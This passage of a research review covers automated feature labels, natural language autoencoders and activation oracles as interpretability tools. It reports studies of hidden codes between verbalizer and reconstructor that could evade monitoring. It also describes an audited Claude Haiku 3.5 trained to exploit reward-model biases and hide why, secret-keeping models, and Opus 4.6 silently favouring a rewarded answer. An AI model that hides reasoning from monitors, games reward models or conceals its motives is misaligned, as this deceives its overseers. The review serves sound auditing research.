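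A wrong label can also get a perfect score on familiar text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used five passages where the neuron was most active and five random ones. Only a random passage containing "2001" could expose the mistake. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five does is about 0.5%.

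Huang and colleagues therefore tested labels both on sentences written to contain what the label names and on text known to activate the neuron. For a sample of 300 labels that had scored at least 0.8 by OpenAI's method, average precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50 and F1 was 0.56. Within this group, the original scores did not predict which labels would do better. SAE features generally get better label scores than neurons do, but random passages are just as unlikely to expose this kind of mistake in an SAE feature's label.

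*Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains why one test is not enough. Testing a label against passages known to activate the feature penalises labels that are too narrow, but not ones that are slightly broad. Testing it against new passages generated from the label does the opposite. *FADE* (2025) combines both kinds of test with a measure of the feature's effect on the model's output, and reports that methods relying on a single measure often produce incomplete or misleading descriptions.

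### What makes a feature fire and what it does

A label can correctly describe when a feature fires without describing the feature's effect. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might make the next word more likely to start with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The label "full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares labels based on a feature's inputs with labels based on its effects. A language model wrote the first kind from the passages that most activated the feature, and the second kind from a list of tokens. Two methods produced these lists. Vocabulary projection applies the studied model's final output step directly to the feature's direction and lists the tokens that the feature most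 promotes or suppresses. Token change raises the feature's activity while the studied model processes 32 random prompts, and lists the tokens whose scores change most. Neither method requires searching a large collection of text for activating passages.

They tested the labels on about 12,000 SAE features and neurons from four language models. In the input test, another language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the other five. In the output test, they steered the model with the feature and with two random features, and a judge chose which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

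Each kind of label did better on the test that matched it. For neurons in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, 86% of input-centred labels passed the input test, compared with 71% for vocabulary projection and 74% for token change. On the output test, for one group of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge matched 49.2% of input-centred labels to the right texts, compared with 56.5% and 54.9% for the other two. Combining the methods usually gave the best results on both tests. The input test is lenient because any difference in the right direction counts as a pass, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the output test as fairly noisy.

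One feature studied by Gur-Arieh and colleagues fires mainly on text about business and competition, and raises the probability of words about war. Neither fact explains the feature alone, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Input-centred and output-centred labels can both pass their tests and still give a reader different ideas of a feature. The researchers compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features where both had passed. The labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23% the output-centred label was more general than the other. For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation.

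Some features are much easier to describe by their effects than by the contexts in which they fire. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation but fires in contexts that have no simple description. Its detection score was only 0.6. Across the features they tested, those with lower fuzzing scores tended slightly to have effects that were easier to describe. Discarding every feature with a low detection or fuzzing score would therefore discard some whose effects are clear.

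Output-centred labels can also help find inputs that activate a feature that never fires on the available text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features from Gemma 2 2B and wrote prompts based on their effects. The prompts activated 62% of the features from residual stream SAEs, but only 9% of those from MLP SAEs. Most of the successful prompts were a start-of-text marker followed by one token, so they reveal little about when these features would fire in ordinary writing.

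### Features that are correct but hard to describe

A language model may write a bad label because the feature itself is hard to describe. OpenAI suggests that some neurons may represent concepts that people have no words for. A feature may also be one part of a calculation that makes sense only when its parts are read together.

Suppose a model has to complete "The weather that day was" with "pleasant" or "extreme". "Pleasant" becomes more likely as the temperature rises to 22 degrees and less likely above that. In the last layer, leaving aside the final rescaling, a feature with activity a adds a × p to the score of "pleasant" and a × q to the score of "extreme", where p and q are fixed. It therefore multiplies the odds of "pleasant" against "extreme" by

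e^(a(p − q))

As a grows, this number can only rise or only fall, so a single feature that tracks the temperature cannot produce both the rise and the fall. The model could use two features, one that favours "pleasant" more as the weather gets warmer and another that starts at 22 degrees and pushes harder in the other direction. The second would probably get the label "hot weather". That is true of when it fires, but it hides the feature's role, which is to correct the first one. (Features in earlier layers can avoid this limit because nonlinear layers follow them.)

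Other awkward features come from the SAE's training. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B that fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which has its own feature. This looks like feature absorption. The natural label, "words beginning with 'sta'", is wrong, and the accurate label includes an exception for "state" that seems arbitrary until the reader sees the other feature. An expert who read the two features' labels separately thought they looked right.

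### How often labels fail

Labels often fail because of the examples used to write them. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written only from a feature's strongest activations were concise and specific but often missed its weaker ones. Labels written from the whole range covered more cases but were sometimes too broad to mean much. A test that uses only strong activations will not show that a label misses the weaker ones.

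Readers can also find a convincing pattern in a direction chosen at random. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an early language model. Annotators read sets of sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT's final layer and found a pattern in 80% of them, compared with 82% for random directions. They found a pattern in only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences, so they were not just seeing patterns everywhere. Sentences that lie close together in activation space tend to be alike, so the top examples for almost any direction will share something. One neuron had three incompatible descriptions, one for each of three collections of text.

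Features of an untrained network can have high label scores too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomized weights. The label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest models. When they fed the trained model random noise in place of its usual token vectors, scores fell almost to chance.

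The labels for the random networks' features may well have been true. Those features tended to fire on one token or a few, and an untrained network still passes on information about which token it received. In the trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, but the label scores did not reflect this difference. A high score therefore does not show that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

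Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, also scored labels for the partly random SAEs that had matched trained ones on causal edits. When the dictionary was kept near its random starting values, the average label score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. The small gap is only weak evidence against trained SAEs, because the score depends only on when features fire, which the encoder determines, and the encoder had trained normally. In a harder test, with the encoder frozen at random values, about 30% of features still scored above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. Some random features can therefore get good labels, but training the encoder makes a clear difference.

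The score of any one feature is also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the scoring with different texts, random samples, labelling models and wordings. On Pythia-160M, the random choice of passages accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and the SAE's design for less than 7%. Detection was the most stable method overall, but its ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another only about as much as chance would predict. The labels' wording stayed similar, so reading them would not reveal this instability. Averages over many features varied much less. A large gap between averages from one pipeline, such as the 0.83 and 0.6 that O'Neill and colleagues report for two encoders, is therefore safer evidence than a single feature's score.

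In the most recent estimate of how many labels are good, by Kim and colleagues, three interpretability researchers assessed an SAE with 16,384 features, using labels from three language models. Each researcher gave a final verdict on about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. Together they rated 45 to 51% of the features as well explained. Most of the others seemed to fire on passages with no common pattern, so a better label would not have helped. These percentages are rough because the classifier's verdicts agreed poorly with a slower review of 233 features. The reviewers found no common pattern in some of those features, yet a rule based only on automatic scores had passed 58% of them as well explained.

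### What a label must be

A label is already in words, so making it legible takes little work. Making it accurate is harder, and a fluent label can hide how little evidence there is for it. A testable label states when the feature fires, what it does to the output, or both as separate claims. For Ronge and colleagues' feature, that might be "fires on the token 'coff', as in coffee and coffin; suppressing it makes the model avoid 'coffin'". This is clumsier than "references to coffee", but someone could test each half and find out if it is wrong.

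The passages that test the first half should include near misses, such as texts about espresso that never use the word "coffee", and should come from sources that the labelling model was not given. Testing the second half requires an intervention. A label that passes both tests still applies only to the kinds of text used in them.

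## Text as the code between two language models

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses text as part of its mechanism, unlike feature labels, which are added after training. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text, and another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Both models are opaque, so a person can read only the text between them.

### How an NLA learns

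Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the verbalizer and the reconstructor from copies of the model they wanted to study. The verbalizer is a complete copy. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the activation replaces one token in that prompt. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, under 500 tokens in all. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the passages inside a separate prompt, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

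If h is the activation, z the text and R(z) the reconstruction, training tries to minimise

loss = average of |h − R(z)|²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first rescale every activation to length 1, so the loss ignores how large it was.

Fresh copies of a language model cannot do this task. The verbalizer has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Training therefore begins with a warm start. The researchers cut off texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each one, asking which features a language model would use to predict the next words and what it must be "thinking about". The verbalizer learned to write Claude's summary from the activation at the end of the text, and the reconstructor learned to produce that activation from the summary. Claude saw the text but not the activation, so its summaries were guesses about the model's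 state. After the warm start, the reconstructions explained about 30 to 40% of the variance.

The two models then trained together without summaries. The reconstructor learned by regression, adjusting its weights to bring its output closer to the true activation. The verbalizer had to use reinforcement learning instead, because a text is a series of separate word choices and the error has no slope between one word and another. For the open models, the verbalizer wrote several texts about the same activation, and training made the texts with below-average error more likely. If four texts have errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, the average is 0.4, so the last text becomes more likely and the first less likely.

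A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from the style it learned in the warm start. Leaving aside a logarithm that the researchers also apply to the error, the reward for a text is

reward = −|h − R(z)|² − β × log(p(z)/p₀(z))

Here p(z) is the probability that the verbalizer now gives the text, p₀(z) is the probability it gave that text just after the warm start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A text that has become 1,000 times more likely since the warm start incurs a penalty of 6.9β.

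By the end of training, the reconstructions explained 60 to 80% of the variance. The gains were roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount. For Gemma 3 27B, training from 38% to 71% took a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

### Why the text stays readable

The squared error compares two lists of numbers and does not measure what the text means. If the verbalizer and the reconstructor used a string of nonsense syllables for each kind of activation, the error could be just as low. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw this in some early runs without the warm start, where the text became garbled while the variance explained went up.

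The verbalizer could also score well by copying the input. The reconstructor is a copy of the studied model's earlier layers, so if it read the original input, it would produce nearly the original activation. Chalnev (2026), who independently developed a similar method in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, thinks this is that method's main problem. The reward favours any text that puts the reconstructor into a similar state, and guessing the input is an easy way to do that. In one of his examples, Alice gives apples to Bob in a word problem, and the description at the word "She" says that Sarah gives away marbles. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs cannot copy the whole input because the studied inputs are longer than the text limit, but their texts sometimes quote whole sentences from it.

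The warm start gives the verbalizer a readable style and the KL term penalizes departures from it, but neither makes the text true. A fluent sentence that names the wrong Korean king may be just as probable under the warm-start model as one that names the right one, so the penalty may not favor the correct sentence.

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?*, altered Claude's summaries to test how much the warm start matters. They counted a statement as plausible if it was objectively true of the world. An NLA that started from entirely implausible statements reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as the normal ones, although reinforcement learning raised its share of plausible statements only from 0.08% to 0.7%. In NLAs with a normal start, the plausible share fell during training from 21% to 7.6%. They studied only NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly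 small model, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that accurate reconstruction makes the text more truthful. The NLA's sensible-sounding statements seem to come from Claude's summaries.

### Searching for a hidden code

Ordinary English can also carry a private code. The verbalizer might pass information to the reconstructor through the order of its points or its choice between synonyms, without a reader noticing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by changing the text and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points and translating it into French each made the reconstruction only slightly worse, and this effect did not grow over training. Rewriting the text to remove contradictions, or condensing it to two or three sentences, made the reconstruction much worse. But those changes also remove information, so this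 result is not clear evidence of a code.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found the same with one released NLA. A language model outside the NLA rewrote each text while keeping its meaning. The rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as swapping in the text for a different activation would have.

These tests would miss a code made of false statements. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), small NLAs described stories built from a template, so the true content of every activation was known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the two models came to rely on false wording. For example, a verbalizer might write "lamp" whenever the story contains a knife, and the reconstructor would learn that "lamp" means a knife. A paraphrase or a French translation would still mention a lamp, so the reconstruction would stay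 accurate.

Dingeto exposed these codes by swapping in a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer. He altered one claim at a time and counted how often the reconstruction got noticeably worse. For the parts of the story that carried codes, this happened 53 to 89% of the time with the original reconstructor and 8 to 23% of the time with the independent one. Altering true claims still affected the output of both. No comparable swap has been reported for the Claude NLAs. The tests on them make a code in the wording unlikely, but a code in the false content remains possible.

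### False claims in fluent text

NLA texts contain many false claims about the input. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' evaluations, writing quality declined steadily during training, while the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Claims were more often true when they concerned general themes rather than details, and when they recurred across neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. Most false claims were still close to the input's subject. For an input about Korean historical records, the NLA named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real court chronicle that the input did not mention.

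The flat rate may not hold for other models. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects both increased as reconstruction improved. They also examined four NLAs that Anthropic released. A language model that saw only the NLA's text answered questions about the input and picked the input's true continuation from ten candidates. Another language model checked each claim in the text against the input.

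| Model studied | Questions answered correctly | Continuation identified | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The last column overstates how much of the text is false, because it also counts claims that the input neither supports nor contradicts, which could include a true statement about what the model is about to write. Even so, the texts are clearly both informative and unreliable. One input gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's text called him Kristopher Ellis, then gave his last name as Scott Gellell, then called him Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but the last two sound a little like "Grizzell", and the reconstructor could plausibly use them.

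Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor's error distinguishes true claims from false ones by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the input increased it more than deleting an unrelated false one. Both trends were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim. Šekrst and Geld point out that the score behaves here like a measure of closeness. A measure of truth would not rate a false claim higher for being on the right subject.

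Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and replaced each with a false alternative. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. That is a lower bound, because his test also missed most cases where he knew the activation held the information. He thinks many of the details were never in the activation, and that the NLA reconstructs well from the gist.

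Denamganaï used the reconstructor to choose between rival texts. The NLA's text for an activation beat texts for activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat versions of itself with one claim made false in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, which is only 1.5 standard errors above chance. He treated the NLA's own text as true, although it probably contained false claims too, which may have made the second comparison harder. Even so, the reconstructor was much better at matching a text to its activation than at detecting a false claim in it.

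The loss can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Suppose the text correctly says that the activation is horizontal, which leaves the first two. A reconstructor that guesses (1, 0) then has an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages 2. Without the text, the same guess has errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. No other guess of length 1 does better in either case, so including the true statement doesn't lower the average loss.

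Real activations will rarely cancel this neatly, but the example led Lek and colleagues to change the reward. The reconstructor now also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. Knowing the activation is horizontal then helps, because it rules out vertical candidates that would otherwise fit the noisy copy. On three models, the change kept most of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of unsupported claims and writing defects.

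A more direct remedy is to reward true claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added 50 final training steps in which a language model judge rewarded claims it could verify and penalised those it could refute. Claims about the input became substantially more accurate. When the researchers applied this reward throughout training, the texts became vague and heavily hedged. The judge can check claims only against the input, so this training does not directly reward accuracy in claims about what the model is doing with that input. It could even make those claims look more trustworthy by surrounding them with accurate claims about the input.

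Bazzani and Mossing also found that more training does not always make the text more useful. All their evaluations improved during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the texts revealed less about when a book was written and how a model had solved a maths problem without writing out its steps.

### Editing the text

A person can change an NLA's text and see whether the studied model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to follow a line ending in "grab it". The NLA's text at the line break suggested that the model was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor. If Δ is the edited reconstruction minus the original one, they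 changed the model's activation h at the line break to

h + α|h| × Δ/|Δ|

where α sets the strength. Taking the difference helps because any error that the reconstructor makes on both texts cancels out. At sufficient strength the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked about half the time, and some of the other endings were odd.

This shows that the text captured something at the line break that influences the next line. It is weaker evidence that the model was planning a rhyme. One of the new lines was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", which does not rhyme with "grab it". If the edit had changed only the planned word, the model should have written a more coherent line around it. The edit may simply have made words about mice more likely, as the researchers acknowledge.

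They also tried replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text. This is a harder test because all the information in the activation must then come from the text. The replacement had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning, it consistently produced "mouse".

In another experiment, the researchers avoided naming the desired answer. The system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's text at the end of the code described the model as knowing that even numbers were rewarded. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" and added the resulting difference to the activation at that one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than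 before, and more often than when they added a random vector.

The edit mentioned penalties but contained no request for odd numbers, so it seems to have acted on something that comes before the choice of number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as evidence that the text captured the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, in which the edit's meaning is built into the vector, so adding the vector may work much like telling the model in its prompt that even numbers are penalised. The same vector might have worked even if the original text had been wrong about the model's state.

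A better control than a random vector could separate these readings: make the same change, from "rewarded" to "penalised", in a text about an unrelated activation, and add that difference instead. If this worked equally well, the original result would show that the reconstructor can turn an English edit into a useful steering vector, but it would give little evidence about whether the NLA had read the original activation correctly. The effect is also fragile. Changing the size of the reward changed how often the model gave even numbers, and the experiment did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

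### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld mainly argue about what a good reconstruction score can support. They imagine an NLA text that says an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is "the model deciding to soften bad news". The description of the vocabulary identifies the state by giving the reconstructor the activation's approximate location, while the phrase about softening bad news describes what the state does.

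If the reconstructor needs only the vocabulary, someone could delete the claim about softening bad news, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would hardly change. Any change after the replacement would reflect how close the reconstruction was to the activation, regardless of which claim was true. An intervention that suppresses the state could distinguish the versions, because they predict different behaviour.

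Šekrst and Geld accept that the edits to "rabbit" and "rewarded" changed the reconstruction and then the model's output. In their view, this shows that those words pick out a region of activation space. It is a separate question whether the state there plays the role that the word suggests. The researchers learned what they did about that role by watching the model's behaviour, and could not have learned it from the reconstruction score.

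That seems right about the score, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely agree. They write that the objective does not require the text to have any semantic relation to the activation, and that the verbalizer could infer things the activation does not contain. They recommend reading NLA texts for recurring themes and treating them as hypotheses to test by other means. In one case study, an attribution graph supported the NLA's explanation of why a model had ignored a tool's output.

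The argument is less convincing as a way of sorting claims, because a claim can both identify a state and describe its role. "The next line will end in 'rabbit'" describes the state's role, but it also helps to locate the activation, since a model's later layers hold a lot of information about the coming output. Anyone can check such a prediction by letting the model continue. Claims about motive, such as "deciding to soften bad news", probably deserve the least trust, because they are harder to check and easier for the verbalizer to add without evidence. Claude's summaries described what a model "must be thinking about", so the verbalizer has learned to write in those terms whatever the activation contains.

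Šekrst and Geld's strongest practical objection is that the recommended check is often unavailable where people most want to use an NLA. Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested or has a hidden goal. They propose putting claims that identify a state and claims about its role in separate fields, and marking the latter as hypotheses until they pass an intervention test. They also suggest a quick screening test in which an auditor edits the claim about the role and checks whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score gives that claim no support. If it does, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and observe the effect.

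The first half of this test is useful for finding claims that have no support. The second half has the same weakness as the reward experiment, because a vector made from a false description can still push the model in the direction its words suggest. Testing rival descriptions against each other would be more informative. If the state in the example is a decision to soften bad news, suppressing it should make a rejection letter blunter. If it only tracks apologetic vocabulary, suppressing it should also affect a harmless request such as "Sorry, could you repeat that?"

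### Asking an activation questions

An NLA writes whatever helps the reconstructor, which may not be what a researcher wants to know. An activation oracle takes an activation and a question, and answers the question in words. It has no reconstructor, so there is no score for how much of the activation an answer captures. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced the task in 2024 under the name LatentQA. Their training data came from conversations in which a hidden instruction told the assistant, for instance, to talk like a pirate. The trainer knows the instruction, so they can supply the right answer to a question about the assistant's tone.

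Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained their oracle on a broader mixture of about a million examples. They kept the LatentQA questions and added seven classification tasks, phrased as questions such as "Is this sentiment positive?" They also trained the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations it received, a task that can be built from any text without human labels. The activations enter through placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt. After the second layer, the method rescales each one to the size of the oracle's own activation at that position, then adds the two. Training took 90 GPU-hours for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with the nearly 600 that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used for reinforcement learning on the smaller Gemma 3 27B.

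The hardest tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from these versions, yet it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, a model followed instructions that its prompt contained only in encoded form, and the oracle reported them correctly 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Oracles matched or beat the best interpretability method on all four auditing tasks, and the best method that uses only prompts on three of them.

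Oracles often guess, though, and their training does not teach them to express uncertainty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some of their own and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10%. When they asked an oracle why an assistant had answered a question about bypassing electronic locks the way it did, the oracle made up a reason about memorable brand names. They think an unprompted NLA text is better evidence than an answer to a leading question. Asking whether the model thinks the user is Russian, for example, suggests a plausible answer.

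In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the problem to the LatentQA data. Many of its questions ask for details that the activations may not contain, so the oracle learns to guess or to stay vague. They replaced these questions with ones about what a model would write next in its reasoning, and also used activations from several layers and text the model wrote itself. The overall benchmark score, adjusted for chance, rose from 0.24 to 0.44. The score for concrete, specific answers rose from 0.08 to 0.21, which is still low. At first, the new questions made the oracle invent more details, because it was making more specific claims. Later changes reduced this, but the oracles still often invent details.

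Bauer and colleagues also found that some reported failures came from how the answers were scored. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. On one test for whether a model was deferring to its user, an oracle had chance-level accuracy of 50%, but its AUROC was 0.83 because it tended to give "Yes" more probability when "Yes" was correct than when it wasn't. Repeated sampling helps with open questions. On the secret-word task, 46.6% of single answers were correct. When the researchers kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, about a fifth of the cases remained, and 94.3% of those were correct.

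### Reading the activation or the input

If an oracle or verbalizer can recover the input from the activation, it can answer most questions by reasoning about that text. It could therefore do well without learning anything about the model's internal state beyond what the input already shows. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tests this possibility. It defines privileged information as information available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs.

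Li and colleagues first tested a benchmark from earlier work, which asks questions such as which currency a country uses. A verbalizer based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on LatentQA answered 64% of the questions correctly on average, and so did an ordinary copy of Llama that saw the input text but no activations. With Ministral 8B, the text-only copy scored 68% and the verbalizer 61%. Li and colleagues then trained a model to rebuild the input from the activations, and answered the questions from the rebuilt text. This method matched the verbalizer on most of the tasks. Success on this benchmark is therefore not evidence that a verbalizer reads anything except the input.

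A harder test used knowledge that only the studied model had. Li and colleagues trained that model on biographies of invented people, then gave it only a name and asked the verbalizer about that person's country or favourite food. When the biographies fitted stereotypes about the names, the verbalizer was often right about the country. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, the verbalizer was nearly always wrong, and its answers matched the unshuffled facts better than the ones the model had learned. When the researchers made up the foods and countries too, the verbalizer scored zero.

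They also ran the reverse test, teaching the verbalizer facts about invented people that the studied model had never seen. A faithful translation of the activations would have scored zero, but the verbalizer scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of this could be guessing among familiar options, but those options also came from the verbalizer, not the activation. The same risk applies to any NLA that starts as a copy of the model under audit, because the verbalizer then has the model's secret in its own weights.

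These experiments used 8-billion-parameter models and narrowly trained verbalizers. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled version with their own invented people, using oracles that came from the original models and had never learned the biographies. Accuracy on open-ended questions was about 14% for the open models, compared with 5% without oracle training, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. These scores are low, but the input contained only a name and the oracle had no other source for the facts. The secret-word results support the same conclusion, since neither the input nor the oracle's training linked the model to its word. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave an NLA the difference between the activations of a secret-keeping model and those of the original model. The NLA's texts revealed the word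 for most of the models they tested.

Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model has but cannot state. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's historical period or an essay writer's native language. For nearly all of the 32 phrasings of each question, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read NLA texts describing four to eight activations from the document than when it read the document itself. All this information was in some sense in the input, and Claude Opus 4.8 could infer much more of it from the document alone than Qwen3-8B could. Given Qwen3-8B's weaker inferences, a verbalizer that only recovered the input and reasoned about it as Qwen normally does should not have provided this advantage. The verbalizer's additional training may still have made it better at such inferences.

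Privileged information would be most useful for explaining why a model did something, but the evidence there is weaker. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and tested whether the NLA's text could show which wrong answers the hint had caused. They identified those answers by also asking each question without the hint. Performance on this test did not improve after the first 100 training steps or with any of their changes to the method. They suggest that an activation may hold little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, a better verbalizer would not help, and an auditor would learn more by removing the hint and running the model again.

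## Which parts safety decisions depend on

An unreliable tool can be safe to use if someone checks its output before acting on it. An NLA text that might be wrong is therefore enough to start an investigation, but may be far too little to justify releasing a model.

### Finding an unknown fault

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an NLA could help an auditor find a fault that nobody had described to it. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Its training began with synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper listing 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. The list included harmless preferences, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and harmful ones, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act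 on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no knowledge of the published work on this target. It could talk to the target, and in different runs it also had an NLA, an SAE or a tool for searching the target's training data. Neither the NLA's training data nor the SAE's included the documents about the invented paper. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the auditor's final reports against a fixed rubric. To succeed, a report had to do more than list odd behaviours; it had to show that the target had knowledge of its biases as a documented phenomenon, for instance by naming the Oxford paper. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the grader's judgements matched theirs.

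According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the training data won 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA across the answer, and found texts describing the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases". NLAs also helped auditors that could search all the training data. SAEs did not reliably help in either setting.

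The NLA mainly helped the auditor connect a behaviour already seen with the motive behind it. It did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditor found. It also did not help when the auditor could search only the first-stage data, because the auditor found the invented paper almost immediately by searching for "reward model". Auditors with only this data did better than auditors with all the training data, who expected the fault to come from later training and mostly searched there.

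### Why readable text helped more than a readable decoder

The auditor needed a description of the target's motive, but the SAE had features only for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes. An SAE's decoder is easy to follow, but the auditor didn't need to follow it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite an earlier test in which auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the invented paper and failed with one trained on other data. The SAE's weakness therefore seems to be the limited set of concepts in its dictionary. A concept that is rare in the training data may never get a direction there, whereas a verbalizer can combine "reward model" and "known bias" in a phrase.

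The win condition may also have favoured text, because a passage that states the motive is easier to cite in a report than a list of features. But Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracles, which are just as opaque, also did well on auditing tasks.

The source of the NLA's answer is less clear. The researchers made the verbalizer from the target itself, as they would when auditing a production model, so it could have answered from its own knowledge of the invented paper. Some evidence suggests that the activation mattered. Mentions of reward-model bias were most common at the token that opens the assistant's turn. NLAs for a later layer did not mention reward models, though they often mentioned particular biases. A verbalizer that only repeated its own knowledge would be less likely to vary by token and layer.

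The source of the information hardly matters when an auditor is looking for a fault. If a copy of the target reveals a secret it learned in the target's training, the auditor has still learned something true about the target. The source would matter if the auditor also claimed that the target was thinking about reward models when it wrote the recipe.

A success rate of 13% is also useful for this purpose because audits can be repeated. If audits were independent, ten of them would have about a 75% chance of finding the root cause at least once, compared with at most 26% for auditors that succeed less than 3% of the time. The developer would then have to work out which of the ten reports was right. In this case, the developer could check whether the model acts on the five preferences that the second stage of training left out, since a model that does whatever it thinks reward models like should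 act on those too.

### Tracing a cause

Sometimes developers know about a fault and want to find its cause. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript where the model answered in Russian, the NLA's texts described the user as a native Russian speaker. These descriptions appeared before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne".

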